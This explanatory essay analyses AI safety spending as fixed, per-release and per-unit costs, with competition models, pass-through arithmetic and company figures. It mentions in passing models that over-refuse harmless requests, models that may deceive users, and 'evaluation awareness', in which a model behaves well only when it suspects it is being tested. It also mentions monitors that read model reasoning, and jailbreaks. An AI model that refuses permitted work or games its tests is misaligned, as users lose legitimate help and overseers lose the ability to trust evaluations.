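# Fixed and Per-Unit Safety Costs in AI, and How a Developer's Size Changes Their Burden

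## What makes a safety cost fixed or per-unit?

The safety costs of artificial intelligence (AI) are what a developer spends, or gives up, to make its models less likely to do harm. A fixed cost stays about the same however many people use a model. For example, a team of safety researchers draws the same salaries whether the company answers a million requests a day or a billion. A per-unit cost, such as the computing power for a filter that reads each question before the model answers it, recurs with every request. As a company grows, it can spread the salaries over more sales, but its bill for the filter grows with sales.

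Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They first train a model by adjusting its internal numbers on a large amount of text and other data until it becomes useful, and they pay for this training before the first sale. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of text about as long as a short word. The computing needed for inference grows with the number of tokens, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build human-level AI, describes this as a business with high fixed costs and a marginal cost close to zero. That description fits a single answer, but a frontier developer serves billions of answers, so a safeguard that adds a tiny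 amount to the cost of each one can be expensive in total.

### The alignment tax

Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of making a system safe, compared with building the same system without that effort. The definition on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of AI safety discussion, includes developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. The same page describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and none. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between.

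The developer pays this tax, but much of the benefit goes to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Companies may therefore have too little reason to spend money preventing them, and a high tax makes this problem worse.

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano in August 2019. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and he called whatever he loses by insisting on alignment the "alignment tax". He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) had argued, similarly, that an aligned advanced AI needs extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot always take the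 fastest route. Yudkowsky expected a careful project to take at least 50% longer than one that cuts every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less.

Researchers who train language models soon used "tax" more narrowly, to mean lost performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) tested models with and without a prompt that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On one set of tests, smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt and larger ones did better, so the tax on the larger models was negative. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, called the tax "an additional cost for aligning the model" and said that techniques with a high tax might never be adopted.

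Usage still varies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "safety tax" only for the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it on safety data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both the capability lost and the difficulty of implementing a technique. A company accounting for its safety costs needs the broader definition, because a safety team's payroll is a cost even though it doesn't lower any benchmark score.

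### Leike's three taxes

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post Jan Leike wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, divides the costs of alignment into three kinds. A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work itself, including researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time a developer takes to turn a freshly trained model into one aligned enough to release. Each day of that time has an opportunity cost if customers would have paid for the unaligned model.

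Benchmark points are hard to compare with dollars, so Leike proposed converting lost performance into the extra computing needed to recover it. If an aligned model scores lower than the unaligned one on some task and needs T% more computing at inference to match its score, the alignment tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing is to generate several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model always needs the best of two answers to match the unaligned model's score, the developer pays for twice as much computing, which is a 100% tax.

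If a developer has to take the best of four answers on a tenth of all tasks, the tax is 30%, not the 40% Leike gives in his other example. He multiplies four by 10%, but the unaligned model would have needed one of those four answers anyway, so only three are extra. By the same count, best-of-two is a 100% tax, not 200%.

Developers still think this way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports on how easily an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

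The conversion works only where more computing can restore the lost performance. It often can't fix over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because a safeguard mistook it for a harmful one. If the model refuses a request every time, sampling more responses doesn't help. Leike's example of a performance tax outside the benchmarks is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Such safeguards leave customers dissatisfied, and that loss can't be measured in extra sampling.

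Other writers had drawn similar distinctions before. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asked whether a safe system could match its rivals in performance, cost and date of arrival. His "cost" combines building a system and operating it, so it doesn't separate fixed from per-unit costs. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, came closer with two tests. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the safe training process without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished product does what people want from advanced AI. Neither test directly addresses running costs, though, and a product can perform very well but cost too much to run.

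### From three taxes to three kinds of cost

For a growing company, the important difference between safety costs is what makes them recur. A fixed cost stays the same however much a model is used. A per-unit cost recurs with every request or token the developer serves. A per-release cost occurs once for each new model, regardless of use, so it is fixed for the model but not for the company. A developer that releases six models in a year pays it six times.

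Leike's development tax includes both fixed and per-release costs. The software for training on human feedback is a one-time investment that later models can share, while each new model needs its own training runs and human ratings. Leike judged that most of the development cost does not depend on model size. His time-to-deployment tax is per-release but includes some one-time work. OpenAI spent about nine months on the alignment steps for GPT-3, but by the time of Leike's post it could get a pretty good model in three months by reusing much of the data and code. He did not expect this saving to last, because more capable models will at some point need new techniques and the one-time work will have to be repeated.

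Whether the performance tax is a per-unit cost depends on how the developer responds to it. If the developer makes up the lost performance with extra inference, the cost is per-unit. If it leaves the loss alone and accepts fewer sales, there is no added spending to record. If it removes the loss in training, the cost is per-release. OpenAI removed most of the loss this way with InstructGPT, by mixing some of the original training data into the alignment stage.

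Some common safeguards do not fit clearly into any of the three taxes. For example, a classifier, a model that labels requests or answers as acceptable or harmful, uses computing power on every request but can leave the main model's abilities unchanged. It is therefore a per-unit cost. It is not a performance tax in Leike's first sense, although his percentage measure suits it well.

Safety costs are harder to classify when a developer uses its own models internally, for training, testing and research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system for training and testing whose detectors run on every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. An engineer would call this a per-unit cost because it rises with the number of tokens, but it doesn't depend on sales and would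 continue if they stopped. Some internal uses can also bear a safety tax that would make a commercial product very hard to sell. In Leike's example of AI systems that do alignment research, if the research needs computing worth 1% of a new model's development cost, even a 1,000% tax raises the total only to 11% of that cost.

Some safety costs depend on a model's capability. OpenAI requires its monitoring only for models above a certain level of ability, and it applies its strictest security rules to work with Astra, a model that it thought might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. Such costs rise in steps, when a model crosses a threshold. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models a smoother rise, in which the effort needed to hold a given risk at a fixed level grows as a power of the model's size or capability. In its reanalysis of data on Pythia, a family of small open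 models, the computing needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much. This fits poorly with Leike's view that model size hardly matters, though Leike was counting staff and software as well as computing. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and his exponents differ from risk to risk, so the rate of growth at the frontier is still unknown.

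### The burden as a share of revenue

Let F be a developer's fixed safety cost for a year, with the year's per-release costs included, and R its revenue. Let v be the safety cost of serving one unit, say a million tokens, and p the price of that unit. If the developer sells Q units, its safety bill is F + vQ and its revenue is pQ. Dividing the bill by the revenue gives the burden:

burden = F/R + v/p

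A hypothetical developer has a fixed safety cost of $20 million a year, so F/R is 20% at a revenue of $100 million and 2% at $1 billion. If it also charges $10 per million tokens and spends 50 cents of that on safeguards, v/p is 5% at either size. The total burden falls from 25% to 7% as the company grows, but it cannot fall below 5% unless v falls or p rises. Once revenue exceeds $400 million, the per-unit term is larger than the fixed term.

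*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes the same split in a formal model of the AI market. A model provider's profit is the fees it collects, minus inference costs proportional to tokens, minus a safety investment it chooses before selling anything. Tsoy compares two ways of charging the businesses that use the model. A fee on each token raises the cost of everything they produce, so they produce less. A flat fee, with inference charged at cost, reduces their profit without changing their output. Economists draw the same contrast between a tax on each sale and a lump-sum tax. A developer's own safety costs should divide in the same way, because the per-unit cost v adds to the cost of every sale, which can let rivals undercut the developer, while the fixed cost F does not.

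In the formula, the price p has to be an average over everything the developer serves. If half of the tokens in the example go to people who pay nothing, the average price drops to $5 and v/p doubles to 10%. F includes monitoring of internal use, so it is not really constant. A richer company tends to train more models and use them more heavily, and F/R falls only as long as F grows more slowly than revenue. Sales lost to delay or over-refusal reduce R and are not counted in F or v.

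Rules can add to any of these terms. For example, companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market (The Next Web, 2026), which is a per-release cost. Eleven common measures are sorted below by the main driver of their cost. Several have a second driver, most often capability, since a more capable model usually needs longer tests and closer monitoring.

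| Safety measure | What mainly makes its cost grow | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research team | Nothing (management sets its size) | Fixed |
| Reusable software for alignment training | Nothing | Fixed |
| Alignment training of a new model | Number of releases | Per-release |
| Safety tests before release, including staged attacks by testers | Number of releases | Per-release |
| Model Report under the EU code | Number of releases | Per-release |
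| Classifier that reads every request or answer | Customer use | Per-unit |
| Probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity | Customer use | Per-unit |
| Extra answers or longer reasoning to win back lost performance | Customer use | Per-unit |
| Staff review of conversations that a classifier has flagged | Customer use | Per-unit |
| Monitoring of models during training and testing | Internal use | Grows with tokens, but counts in F |
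| Isolation and security of research systems | Model capability | Fixed between thresholds, with a step up at each |

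## Why does a per-unit cost hurt more against rivals?

A per-unit safety cost changes which sales are worth making, which a fixed cost usually doesn't do. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to take on one more customer. It weighs the revenue against the cost of computing for the customer's requests, including any safety filters. Its safety team's salaries don't affect the decision. If the filters turn the sale into a loss, the developer must charge more or let the customer go, and a rival without filters can then make the sale. The salaries lower the developer's profit but don't help the rival win the customer.

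Fixed costs instead affect the decision whether to be in the business at all. A company that can't earn enough from its sales to pay its safety team will eventually close, or will never start.

Competition authorities rely on the same distinction. In its merger guidelines, quoted by the consultancy Compass Lexecon (2022), the European Commission considers savings in variable or marginal costs (the costs of producing additional units) more likely to lower consumer prices than savings in fixed costs. It considers the link between fixed costs and prices less direct, at least in the short run.

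### An example with two firms

Cournot competition, a standard economic model, shows how large the difference can be. Each firm chooses its output independently and the market determines the price, as the University of Toronto's *Cournot's duopoly model* explains. Suppose that firms A and B sell identical products that cost $40 per unit to produce, and that the price is 100 − Q dollars when they sell Q units between them. The two firms settle at 20 units each, where neither can earn more by changing its own output. The price is then $60, so each firm earns $20 per unit, or $400 in total.

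If B sells 20 units, A's profit from selling q units is q × (40 − q). This is $400 at 20 units and $399 at 19 or 21. A fixed safety cost of $69 lowers each of these profits equally, so 20 units is still A's best choice. A safety cost of $4 per unit changes the formula to q × (36 − q), and A's best choice drops to 18 units, which would earn it $324.

A's cut in output raises the price, so B can profitably expand to 21 units. That lowers the price, so A cuts its output a little further and B expands a little more. They settle at about 17.3 units for A and 21.3 for B, at a price of $61.33. A's market share has fallen from 50% to 44.8% and its profit to about $300.

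A's profit has fallen by just under $100, though it spent only about $69 on safety. It also lost about $53 that it would have earned on the sales it gave up, and recovered about $23 through the higher price on its remaining sales. B's profit rises to $455, although all B did was pick up sales that A gave up. If A had spent the same $69 on a fixed cost, it would have kept half the market and earned about $331.

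| Safety cost | Price | A's share | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60.00 | 50% | $400 | $400 |
| A pays $4 per unit | $61.33 | 44.8% | $300 | $455 |
| A pays a fixed $69 | $60.00 | 50% | $331 | $400 |
| Both pay $4 per unit | $62.67 | 50% | $348 | $348 |

AI developers publish prices and let customers decide how much to buy, so a model in which firms choose quantities fits them only loosely. When firms with somewhat different products compete on price, a rival's reaction usually reduces the harm to a firm whose costs rise. *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review by RBB Economics for the United Kingdom's Office of Fair Trading, gives the example of a firm that raises its price by £0.70 after its unit cost rises by £1. Its rival then faces less competitive pressure and typically raises its own price too, though by less. The first firm still tends to lose sales to its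 rival, but fewer than if the rival had kept its price the same.

### When one firm pays and when all pay

Pass-through is the part of a cost increase that reaches customers as a higher price. When A alone bears the $4, the price rises by $1.33, so pass-through is one third. When both firms bear it, the price rises by $2.67, so pass-through is two thirds. Their shares stay equal. Each firm spends about $75 on safety but loses only $52 in profit, and customers pay much of the difference.

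For Cournot markets with constant unit costs, RBB Economics gives a simple rule: pass-through of a cost that one firm bears equals pass-through of a cost that all bear, divided by the number of firms. The industry-wide rate is

pass-through = 1 / (1 + θ(1 + E))

Here θ measures how weak competition is. It is 0 under perfect competition, 1 for a monopoly, and one divided by the number of firms in a Cournot market with identical firms. E measures how the demand curve bends and is 0 for a straight line, as in the example. When all firms bear the cost, they pass on two thirds of it if there are two firms and 83% if there are five. If only one of the five bears the cost, it can pass on only 17%. So as the number of rivals grows, a developer that pays for safety alone recovers less of the cost, while an industry in which every firm pays recovers more.

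These rates depend on the shape of demand. If the demand curve bends strongly enough, prices can rise by more than the added cost. RBB Economics also found few studies that measure pass-through for individual firms. Those studies give some support to the idea that firms pass on more of a cost they share with rivals than of one they bear alone, but they don't clearly show how large the difference is.

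In most real cases, probably more than one firm pays the safety cost, but not all do. If the example had a third identical firm, each would earn $225 before any safety cost. If one firm pays $4 per unit, its profit drops to $144. If two pay, each of them earns $169, and if all three pay, each earns $196. Each additional payer therefore raises the profits of the firms already paying. But when two firms pay, the third earns $289, and it would lose $93 by paying too.

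Voluntary safety measures face this problem. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't bear significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. The report describes a similar problem between countries, which may hesitate to slow their own developers if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. A national rule that adds a per-unit cost applies equally to domestic rivals, but foreign rivals keep the advantage of avoiding that cost, at least where they can sell without following the rule.

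### A market ten times larger

If the original market had ten times as many customers with the same tastes, A and B would each sell 200 units at $60 and earn $4,000 without safety costs. A fixed cost of $69, which was 17% of A's profit in the small market before safety costs, would be 1.7% here. The per-unit cost of $4 would still cut A's share to 44.8% and its profit by 25%, to about $3,004. A would now spend about $693 a year on that per-unit cost.

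A growing company rarely holds its safety budget constant, though. In Tsoy's model of the AI market, businesses that use a model choose how much data to collect for its safety training. The data costs the same regardless of sales, but it prevents more accidents as use grows, so a larger market makes more safety training worthwhile. If the avoidable cost of accidents falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, the amount a business wants grows as the square root of the market's size. In a market ten times larger, it would want about 3.2 times as much data. The fixed cost would then fall by about two thirds as a share of revenue, rather than the nine tenths it would fall if the budget stayed constant.

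### Spreading research over more output

The same arithmetic affects how much research is worth doing. Clancy's *Big firms have different incentives* gives the example of a process that makes each car $1 cheaper to build. The process is worth $10,000 to a company that expects to sell ten thousand cars and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million. Likewise, cutting a safety filter's cost by $1 per million tokens is worth a hundred times as much to a developer that serves a hundred times as many tokens.

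*A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) used this idea, known as cost spreading, to explain why larger firms within an industry do more research and development (R&D) but get less out of each dollar they spend on it. A large firm can apply each improvement to more output, so it can profitably fund projects whose returns would be too small for a small firm. These extra projects lower its average results per dollar even though each is profitable. Many economists had concluded from this pattern that size gives no advantage in research, but cost spreading suggests that the pattern results from an advantage of size.

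The argument needs some assumptions, which *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) applies to research on processes and research on new products. Process innovations improve how a firm makes its existing products. They are harder to sell separately than new products and lead to less growth, so their value depends more on what the firm already produces. *Do Large Firms Pursue More Process Innovation?* (Koo and Cozzarin, 2021) sets out a version of the model in which a firm can't license a process innovation at all.

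Safety research only partly meets these conditions. A developer may keep a cheaper filter to itself, but much alignment research is public, and Leike argues that developers should share progress on alignment freely. A small developer can use a published method without paying for the research behind it. AI companies can also grow very quickly, and one that expects ten times as many customers next year has reason to pay for research that its current sales would not justify. Both facts reduce the advantage of size but don't remove it, because someone still has to adapt a published method to each developer's systems.

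The evidence from other industries is mixed. If Cohen and Klepper are right, larger firms should devote a larger share of their research to process innovation. Koo and Cozzarin tested this on 5,077 observations of Canadian manufacturers from surveys in 2009 and 2012. They found support for the prediction in manufacturing as a whole but only weak support within individual industries, which is where Cohen and Klepper's claim applies. The arithmetic of cost spreading is hard to dispute, but it seems to explain only part of what firms do.

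### Is a 10% tax prohibitive?

Leike wrote that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since a developer that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. He thought this especially likely for models sold through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. These customers can easily switch to another model.

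The $4 cost in the two-firm example is a 10% tax on the original unit cost. It cuts A's profit by a quarter and its market share by about five points. This serious loss drives A out of the market only if A's other fixed costs exceed $300. A 10% increase in cost also raises the price by less than 10%. Even if A could pass the full $4 on to customers, a $60 price would rise by less than 7%.

The example assumes identical products, which makes the loss larger. Tsoy uses a version of the Cournot model in which a number, γ, measures how easily one firm's product can replace another's. With the example's demand and costs, γ close to 1 gives the result above. At γ = 0.5, the same $4 cost reduces A's profit by 17%, and A keeps 47.1% of sales. As γ approaches 0 and the firms hardly compete, the loss shrinks to 13%, almost all of it because A's product is more expensive to make.

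*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies how easily customers replace one AI model with another, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies may host the same open model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run. Comparing hosts of the same model from day to day largely separates the effect of price from that of quality. The paper estimates a price elasticity of about −1.1, so a host that charges 10% more sells about 10% fewer tokens. This is a surprisingly mild response for a nearly identical product, and it counts against Leike's claim.

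However, the estimate covers short-run changes, while Leike was writing about the long run. If a host's customers always responded this weakly to price, it could profit by raising its price to about ten times its marginal cost. That is hard to believe in a market where more than 20 companies host some of the models. Customers probably respond more strongly over months than over days. OpenRouter also chooses the host automatically for some requests, so part of the measured response comes from its software rather than from customers.

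Price matters less in the choice between different models than Leike feared. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet handled only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. The researchers suggest that benchmarks may not capture differences in ability, or that customers care about reputation, privacy and support. If most use stays with closed models that cost several times more, a 10% difference in price is unlikely to decide which model customers choose.

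Customers can move quickly, as Leike said, but they seem to move mainly for better models. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025. Google passed 40% by the middle of the year, and from late August xAI took substantial share from both. None of the ten leading models in December had existed in February. A safeguard that makes a model noticeably worse at programming could therefore lose a developer more customers than one that makes the model 10% more expensive. The risk is smaller for simpler work such as translation, for which OpenRouter's customers used much less capable models than for programming.

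Leike's own example, the image generator DALL·E 2, concerns usefulness rather than price. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike warned that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it without paying a provider, which alone might have made it popular. The case is consistent with a safety tax that drives users to rivals, but it can't show how much of the difference in adoption the safeguards caused.

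Some customers will also pay for safety. If the $4 safeguard made A's product worth $4 more to every buyer, A's handicap would disappear. If it made the product worth $2 more, A would earn about $348 instead of $300. With InstructGPT, alignment made the product better and far cheaper to run for the same quality. In Leike's account, most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to unaligned models of similar size, and in one comparison people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions.

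Buyers have the most reason to pay for safety when an accident would harm them. Tsoy describes a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency is willing to pay for a safer model, and the model's developer can charge for the improvement. Buyers have less reason to pay to prevent harm to third parties, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis. A business has little reason to pay for a filter that stops someone else from using the same model to design a weapon, so the filter's full per-unit cost puts the developer at a disadvantage against rivals without one.

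### When a fixed cost does affect competition

Real companies often count fixed costs when they set prices. Altomonte (2015) reports on a survey of more than 14,000 European firms. Among those that set their own prices, about 75% said they add a markup to total costs, and only 25% said they add it to variable or marginal costs. If A priced this way, it would treat a fixed cost of $69 spread over 20 units as an extra cost of about $3.50 per unit, nearly as much as the $4 safeguard. In the market ten times larger, the same fixed cost would add about 35 cents per unit. A developer that prices this way loses the protection that the textbook model predicts, but it still benefits from size.

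Habit may be part of the explanation. *Fixed Cost Magnitude, Fixed Cost Reporting Format, and Competitive Pricing Decisions* (Buchheit, 2004) reports an experiment in which participants set prices in markets with two sellers. Economic theory says they should have ignored their fixed cost, because they had already incurred it and could not recover it. Instead, as the fixed cost rose, they first lowered their prices and then raised them, which meant they reported losses less often. Kellogg Insight's *Seeing Profit Despite Misunderstood Pricing Strategy* describes a model by the economists Al-Najjar, Baliga and Besanko in which firms with differentiated products learn to include fixed costs in their prices because doing so is profitable.

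A shortage of money gives a firm a better reason to raise its price when a fixed cost rises. *Fixed costs matter even when the costs are sunk* (Kamphorst, Mendys-Kamphorst and Westbrock, 2020) considers a firm whose sales today increase its profits later, for example because customers find it inconvenient to switch. Such a firm does best by charging less now than the price that would maximise its current profit. If it has little money and can't borrow, a higher fixed cost may force it to charge more now.

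With the demand and unit cost from the earlier example, a developer with no rivals would earn the most this year, $900 before fixed costs, by selling 30 units at $70. To win future customers, it prefers to sell 40 units at $60 and earn $800. Fixed costs of up to $800 don't change its plan. If they rise to $850, it has to earn at least that much this year, so it sells about 37 units at about $63. If they rise above $900, it fails whatever it charges. Kamphorst and colleagues show that the price can also rise in a milder case, where the firm can borrow but pays higher interest as its debt grows.

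A young AI company that sells cheaply to attract customers while its investors' money runs down could easily be in this position. Hiring a safety team would then force it to raise prices or leave it less money for winning customers. A company with large reserves could pay the same salaries and keep its prices low, so here a fixed cost does give an advantage to the rival with more money.

Fixed costs also limit how many competitors a market can support. With three firms in the example's original market, the price is $55, and each firm earns $225 before fixed costs. If safety work costs each firm $200, all three can continue. If it costs $250, they can't all survive. Once one leaves, the other two earn $400 each before fixed costs, and the price rises to $60. Customers pay more because a competitor has left, even though the remaining firms ignore the fixed cost when choosing their output. In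 the market ten times larger, the same $250 would leave room for eleven firms, all just breaking even. A per-unit cost can also drive firms out, since those that pass on only part of it have less left to pay their fixed costs.

An established firm may be able to use a newcomer's fixed costs to keep it out of the market. Suppose the firm has the original market to itself, and a newcomer would have to spend $100 to start. The established firm can keep the newcomer out by selling 40 units at $60. The newcomer could then make at most $100 before that cost, by selling 10 units, which would only just cover it. If safety work raises the start-up cost to $225, the established firm can cut its output to 30 units, charge the monopoly price of $70 and still keep the newcomer out. This works only if the newcomer believes that the established firm would maintain its output after a rival arrived.

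*Understanding How Price Responds to Costs and Production*, a study of 450 US manufacturing industries, gives two possible reasons why prices in those industries don't closely follow marginal cost. One is that firms set prices to discourage new competitors. When they do, a newcomer's fixed costs help set the price that everyone pays, so a safety requirement could raise prices even if it added nothing to the cost of serving a customer.

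## Which AI safety costs are roughly fixed, and how large are they?

The safety costs that depend least on customer use are research staff, alignment training, tests for dangerous capabilities, expert red-teaming, security, and external assessment. Developers rarely publish what they spend on these. They more often report staff numbers or a share of computing power, and most of the recent figures come from Anthropic, so any estimate in dollars involves some guesswork.

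### Research staff

Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as people intend, and to notice when they don't. Their main costs are salaries and computing for experiments. Anthropic says on its policy page that hundreds of its people work to protect against AI's downsides, though that count may include policy and enforcement staff as well as researchers. To give a sense of scale, if we assume there are 300 of them and each costs the company $1 million a year, the total would be $300 million a year. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, and half a year of those safety costs would be about 1.5% of that.

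A single safety team can be small. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The team studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and OpenAI had announced it less than a year earlier. A cost that doesn't depend on sales can evidently still be easy to cut. Departures also add a cost that payroll doesn't record, because replacements need time to learn the work. Fortune (2024) lists eight departures, including cofounder John Schulman's, which came after the team's two leaders resigned.

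Software can let the same number of staff oversee more activity. Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. If the agents became twice as active, people could still review 50 a week. Salary costs would stay the same, but only because people would be reading half as large a share of the flagged transcripts.

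### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers measure and publish three things, including how they divide their computing. For the week of 13–20 July 2026, the company estimated that safety research took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers this conservative. The estimate excludes the computing that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers and any safety research that also made models more capable. For research and development that relies on AI to do the work, the safety share was about 12%.

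Anthropic's total research budget of $9.74 billion for the half-year gives a rough upper limit in dollars. If all of it had gone on computing, and safety research had kept its share from that July week throughout, safety research would have used about $580 million. The budget also covers salaries, so the true figure is probably well below that. Even half of $580 million would be about two thirds of the $433 million that Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

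Anthropic has published this figure for only one week, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 6% is typical or whether the share is rising or falling. Training a new frontier model can occupy a large part of a developer's chips for a long time, and the safety share falls during such a run even if the safety teams work exactly as before.

The figure also understates work that people do. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of computing doesn't show its share of total effort. A hypothetical developer might spend $80 million on computing for research and $20 million on researchers. If its safety teams use 6% of the computing ($4.8 million) and employ a quarter of the researchers ($5 million), safety takes 9.8% of the research budget. A team that interviews biologists about weapons risks, or reads through transcripts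 by hand, could be expensive and hardly appear in the computing figures. A count of researchers' hours would measure this work better.

Computing has the advantage that outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a possible check. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the hours used, the person or team responsible, the model and the type of work, then publish totals. They think thorough audits could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

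That would be good enough for their purpose of checking whether companies have slowed down capabilities research, which in their illustration takes 66% of computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. It would be much less useful for comparing safety budgets, because an error of six percentage points would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. The auditors would also have to decide how to treat research that serves both safety and capabilities, and a company that counted it as safety work could report a much higher share than Anthropic did for the same activities.

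### Alignment training

A freshly trained language model continues whatever text it receives. Alignment training turns it into a model that follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists the steps at the time of InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT. Staff collected requests and examples of good answers, then trained the model on them. Next, they asked people to compare pairs of the model's answers, trained a second model to predict people's preferences, and used its scores to train the first model further. Finally, people evaluated the result. Most steps needed several attempts and some debugging.

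In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike made a "pretty rough" guess that all this cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Models and training methods have changed a great deal since then, so the number is now mainly of historical interest. He thought model size hardly affected this cost, so he expected a model ten times larger or smaller to take a similar effort. If that still held for a model that cost 100 times as much to develop as GPT-3, the same work would be 0.05–0.2% of its development cost.

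Leike doubted that developers would let the share fall like this. He wrote that a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment effort, such as a bigger team. His argument implies that the required cost of alignment training is fixed, but that companies choose to spend more on it as their models get more expensive. Outsiders can't easily tell required spending from optional spending, because a company that spends ten times as much on aligning a larger model could be solving harder problems or doing a more thorough job.

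Leike's 5–20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so the two figures don't show that safety has become cheaper. Leike counted the entire cost of InstructGPT, including work that made it more useful and that OpenAI would have wanted for commercial reasons, while Anthropic excluded such work. Leike also compared the cost of aligning one model with the cost of developing another, whereas Anthropic measured a week of research computing.

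### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Before a release, developers test whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or do AI research with little human help. They also look for signs that the model might deceive its users or work against them. Government bodies do some of the testing. Anthropic submits its models before release to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Taxpayers presumably pay for much of the work these two bodies do, but the developer has to provide access and answer questions.

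The computing cost of an automated test is roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts per task, the tokens per attempt, and the price per token. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, the model tries each one ten times, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens at a list price of $10 per million. Each attempt costs $20, and the test costs $100,000. A developer running its own model would pay less. If the next model uses ten times as many tokens on each task, the cost rises to $1 million, which is still under 0.1% of a research budget of several billion dollars.

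People probably cost more than computing here. Someone has to write tasks the model hasn't seen, check that they measure a real danger, and judge what the results mean. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of how much judgement this takes. Its part on misalignment in high-stakes settings alone runs to more than 60 pages, with separate arguments about known and unknown forms of misalignment, a review of internal monitoring, and a section on how the company approves models for internal use.

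The same report lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, a cheap test is worthless. Testers must then build more realistic settings or find other kinds of evidence, and the cost of doing so rises with the model's abilities, regardless of how many people use it.

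### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and might look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model gives help it should refuse. Anthropic gets some of this testing through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. It runs them through the company HackerOne, with programmes for its classifiers and for ordinary security flaws. The cost depends on how many flaws people find and how much the developer pays for each. A developer with ten times as many customers doesn't have ten times as many flaws, though it may attract more determined attackers and have to offer larger bounties.

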